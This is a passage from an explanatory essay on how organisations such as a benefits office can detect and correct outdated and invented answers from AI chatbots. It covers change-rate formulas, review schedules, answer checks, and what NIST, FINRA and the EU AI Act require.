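That difference affects which checks people can get. Free Law Project offers its citation lookup for free, but in November 2026 it was still building the citator it had announced by May 2025. Until the citator is finished, users who need one generally have to pay for a commercial service. Hicks notes that most of the cases in Charlotin's database involve people who represent themselves. These litigants can check for free whether a case exists, but they may not be able to afford to check whether it is still good law.

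Professional practice therefore supports keeping separate records of outdated and invented sources, though not necessarily using separate procedures to find them. A hospital or law firm with a current reference tool can catch both errors by checking each source once. But an organisation may buy or build only the cheaper check, which tests whether a source exists, and wrongly assume that a source needs no further checking once it passes.

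Neither kind of record replaces reading the source. More than a third of the same 100 entries from Charlotin's database involved a misrepresented source, such as a real case that did not support the argument. Misrepresented sources were far more common than reliance on repealed law, and many could have passed both a lookup and a citator check.

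## Which controls fit which error

A law firm can pay for a citator that someone else keeps current, but most organisations that offer a chatbot have to keep its sources up to date themselves. Suppose a benefits office has a chatbot that explains 400 rules, such as payment rates, income limits and appeal deadlines, and each rule changes every two years on average. The office has to decide what to check, how often, and who should do it.

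### Why a release test is not enough

Let ρ be the average number of times a rule changes per year, and *t* the time in years since someone last confirmed it. Split *t* into *n* short intervals. The chance that the rule gets through all of them unchanged is about (1 − ρ*t*/*n*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which approaches exp(−ρ*t*) as *n* grows. The chance of at least one change is therefore

1 − exp(−ρ*t*).

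Elbadry and colleagues apply this formula to the time since a model's training cutoff. For an office that checks its rules, the relevant period starts at the last check, because a rule confirmed yesterday is very probably still right today, however old the model is.

In this example ρ is 0.5. After one month, each rule has about a 4% chance of having changed, so about 16 of the 400 have. After six months the chance is 22%, and about 88 have changed. The chatbot may avoid some outdated answers by searching for the new rule, but a test on release day cannot detect any of these changes. Repeating the test six months later helps only if the testers update the answer key first.

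A release test can measure fabrication, however. If testers ask 1,000 varied questions, some about benefits that do not exist, and 20 answers contain an invention, the rate is 2%, give or take about one percentage point. It should stay near 2% unless the model, its instructions or the users' questions change. It could rise if people start asking about a new benefit that the documents do not cover, or if the supplier changes the model without notice. The office should therefore repeat the test after any change to the system and check a small sample of real answers in between.

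The formula also helps to set the time between checks. If the office accepts a probability *p* that a rule has changed unnoticed, it should check again after

*t* = −ln(1 − *p*)/ρ.

With *p* at 5%, a rule that changes every two years needs a check about every 37 days. One that changes every ten years needs a check every six months, and one that changes four times a year needs a check every five days. The office can choose a smaller *p* for a deadline that could make someone lose a benefit than for the opening hours of a local branch.

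### When many rules change on one date

The formula assumes that each rule changes at a constant rate and independently of the others, but benefit rules often change together on set dates. Suppose half of the 400 rules are payment rates that change every 6 April, and the other half never change. The average is still one change per rule every two years, so the formula predicts about 16 changed rules after any month. But a check on 1 April would find no changes, and five days later 200 rules would be out of date. With monthly checks, the chatbot could give old rates until 1 May. The office knows in advance that rates change on 6 April, so it should prepare the new rates and test them that day.

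An average rate can also overstate how many rules have changed. If 40 rules change five times a year and the other 360 never do, the average is the same, but only about 37 rules have changed after six months. The office should therefore estimate ρ separately for each rule or type of rule.

Past changes are an imperfect guide to future ones. When Elbadry and colleagues ranked facts by their past rate of change, the AUROC (0.5 is chance) was 0.81 for football coaches and similar posts but only 0.65 for the owners of organisations. A fact with no recorded change gets a rate of zero, so under the formula it would never need another check. Adding half a change to every count is a simple correction. A rule that has stayed the same for ten years then has a rate of 0.05 changes a year and needs a check about once a year.

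### Controls for outdated answers

Most controls for staleness apply to the chatbot's documents. The office can record each rule's start date and, if known, its end date. It needs both because a legislature may approve an increase in November that starts in April, and someone may ask in May about a payment for March. In the experiments by Ahmed and colleagues, stating the end date was enough for large models to stop using an old rule at the right time, while moving recent documents up the search results helped only a little.

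Most rules have no known end date, so they need a review date instead. The office also has to decide what the chatbot should do if nobody has checked a rule by that date. The chatbot could stop using the document, which leaves users without an answer that is probably still right, or keep using it with a warning. Stopping is safer for appeal deadlines, while a warning is enough for opening hours.

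Change alerts shorten the time that an outdated rule stays in use. The office can subscribe to official notices, or run a program every night that compares official pages with the previous day's copies. If staff check and correct all the rules at intervals of *T* years, the average share that is out of date is

1 − [1 − exp(−ρ*T*)]/(ρ*T*).

About 46 of the 400 rules are out of date at a typical moment with checks every six months, and about eight with monthly checks. If alerts let staff correct every change within two days, the number falls to about one.

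Alerts can miss changes that come from an unexpected source. Pennsylvania's rule on undated ballot envelopes changed through a court ruling, so a program that monitored only the text of the election law could have missed it. Each source needs a named owner who receives the alerts, confirms the new rule and follows developments that no alert covers. A deputy should receive the alerts too, because the list of owners will become outdated when people change jobs.

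The chatbot can also date its answers, for example by saying that staff last confirmed a rate on 3 March. This date is more useful than the page's publication date or the model's training cutoff, which don't show whether the rule still applies. Even if few users act on the date, it would help an adviser who later sees the answer identify which version of the rule it was based on.

### Controls for invented answers

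An invented rule appears in none of the office's documents, so reviewing them will not reveal it. The office has to check the answers.

An existence check is easier here than for academic references because the office can list all its own forms, benefits and branches. Before the chatbot sends an answer, a program can check every form number and benefit name in it against that list. A support check then compares the other claims with the passages the chatbot used. This can catch a made-up payment of £14.20, which contains no name to look up.

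If no passage supports a claim, the chatbot should leave it out or refer the user to an adviser. Some people will then not get an answer that the chatbot could have given correctly. Staff should count these needless referrals as well as the invented claims that the rule prevents.

### Controls that work on both

For fixed amounts, the office can keep the current rates in a table and have software copy the number from it into each answer, so the model never writes the number itself. This prevents both outdated and invented rates as long as the table is correct, though the system could still choose the wrong row.

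Records of past answers help staff correct both kinds of error. FINRA, the body that oversees American brokerage firms, suggests in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) that firms consider storing prompts and outputs and tracking which model version they used and when. The benefits office should also record which version of each document the chatbot used. If staff discover on 1 May that they missed a rule change on 6 April, they can find the people who received the old rule in between. They can also find people who were told about an invented form by searching the records for its name. These records will contain personal information, so the office needs to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

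The table sets out the duties for each error.

| | Staleness error | Fabrication error |
|---|---|---|
| **What triggers a check** | A notice of change, a new rule's start date or a review date | An answer that makes a factual claim, or a change to the model, its instructions or its search settings |
| **Who can do it** | The owner of the source, helped by the authority that makes the rule | Software for each answer, and evaluators for tests and samples |
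| **What evidence it needs** | The current rule, earlier versions and the dates when each applied | A complete list of genuine forms, benefits and branches, and the passage behind each claim |
| **How often** | At every known change, and at intervals that depend on the rate of change and the possible harm | On every answer if possible, with a full test before each release |
| **How to repair it** | Update the rule, label or remove old copies, and contact people who received the old answer | Correct or block the answer, contact people who received it, and adjust the checks or the rule for abstaining |

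A chatbot can give a wrong answer even when the document is correct, so after updating a rule, staff should also ask the chatbot about it directly and give it a request that depends on the rule without mentioning it.

### What current rules ask for

NIST, the US standards agency, published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. In an appendix on how AI differs from ordinary software, NIST warns that training datasets may become outdated relative to the setting in which people use the system.

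NIST's companion profile for generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), lists 12 risks, none of which is specifically outdated information. The closest is "confabulation", which NIST defines as confidently stated but erroneous or false content. An old payment rate presented as current would fit that definition. But NIST attributes confabulation to the way models predict text and does not mention that a fact may have changed since training.

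The profile suggests that organisations verify sources and citations before release and during later monitoring. It also recommends comparing outputs with known correct data, and considering changes such as "drift" and "decay" in contracts with suppliers. An organisation could follow the advice on citations and still miss an outdated answer, because the page supporting it may be genuine but old. NIST quotes a definition of trustworthy information that includes "reasonable expectations about when its validity may expire", but none of its suggested actions involves expiry dates.

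A later NIST report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), presents findings from three workshops and a review of 87 papers. One participant asked, "How to detect when a model becomes stale?" The report leaves open who should monitor a system, how often, and whether checks should follow events or a schedule. It also notes a lack of reliable reference answers for checking systems in use. These problems are easier to solve for benefit rules than for AI in general, because the authority that changes a rule normally publishes both the new version and its start date. The office can run most checks when a rule changes and use scheduled checks to catch any changes it missed.

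The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its accuracy duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their life. Article 72 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, to collect and analyse data on its performance after release. Neither article mentions outdated information, but both could cover it. A system that answers correctly at release but gives outdated rules six months later is not performing consistently, as Article 15 requires.

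The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The listed uses include evaluating whether someone qualifies for essential public benefits. A chatbot that only explains the rules would probably fall outside that category, even though an outdated explanation could stop someone from applying.

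The Act also divides responsibility between the provider, which may supply the model and the software, and the deployer, here the benefits office, which supplies the documents the system retrieves. Under Article 26, a deployer that controls a high-risk system's input data must ensure that the data are relevant to the system's purpose. A repealed rule is arguably not relevant to a question about current benefits, but the article does not specify how often the deployer should check.

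FINRA lists outdated information as a cause of bias. It defines bias as skewed or incorrect output caused by a model's design or by limited or inaccurate data, "including outdated training data leading to concept drifts". It defines hallucinations as inaccurate or misleading information that a model presents as fact, and gives misrepresented rules as an example of the risk. If a chatbot gives a customer last year's trading rule, the error could therefore count as both.

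Because of this overlap, a brokerage firm that assigns hallucinations to one team and bias to another may send the outdated rule to people who mainly look for unfair treatment. FINRA's wording on bias also mentions only outdated training data, so it does not clearly cover an old rulebook page that a search tool retrieves. FINRA suggests regular human checks for "errors or bias", which would cover both problems if the reviewers use the current rulebook.

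### The case for a single system

A defender of a single system can point out that the benefits office has one budget and that every separate procedure needs staff, training and records. Participants in workshops described by Rao, Keller and colleagues named cost, administrative burden and a shortage of qualified people as obstacles to monitoring. With two teams, each might assume the other was responsible for a doubtful answer. People who use the chatbot want the right amount and date, whatever caused the error. One answer can contain both an old payment rate and an invented deadline, and splitting it between two procedures would only delay the correction.

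Checking answers against a complete list of current rules exposes both outdated and invented answers, and the office needs only one complaint form, one set of records and one team with the authority to correct answers. A small organisation whose chatbot relies on ten pages that an employee rereads every Monday would gain little from a separate procedure for outdated answers.

The argument is weaker when nobody can check every answer, because a routine that finds inventions may then miss outdated answers. Suppose the office's chatbot gives 20,000 answers a month, spread evenly over the 400 rules, and staff check a random sample of 200. If 2% of the answers contain an invention, the sample will include about four, enough to show a problem. But if one rule has changed, the chance that the sample contains no answer about it is (399/400)<sup>200</sup>, or 61%. The chatbot could give the old rule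 to about 50 people that month without reviewers seeing any of those answers. A tester with a list of rule changes can find the same error with one question.

The controls also differ in how much work they require. About 17 changes a month affect the 400 rules. If each takes half an hour to confirm and test, the work takes about eight and a half hours a month and benefits every later answer about those rules. But confirming the rules does not catch invented forms, so the office still has to check the answers.

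The office would not need to rely on samples if, as the defender might suggest, software compared all 20,000 answers with a complete and up-to-date list of rules. But someone would have to notice each rule change and enter it on the right day. Until then, the software would approve answers that gave the old rule and might reject correct answers that gave the new one.
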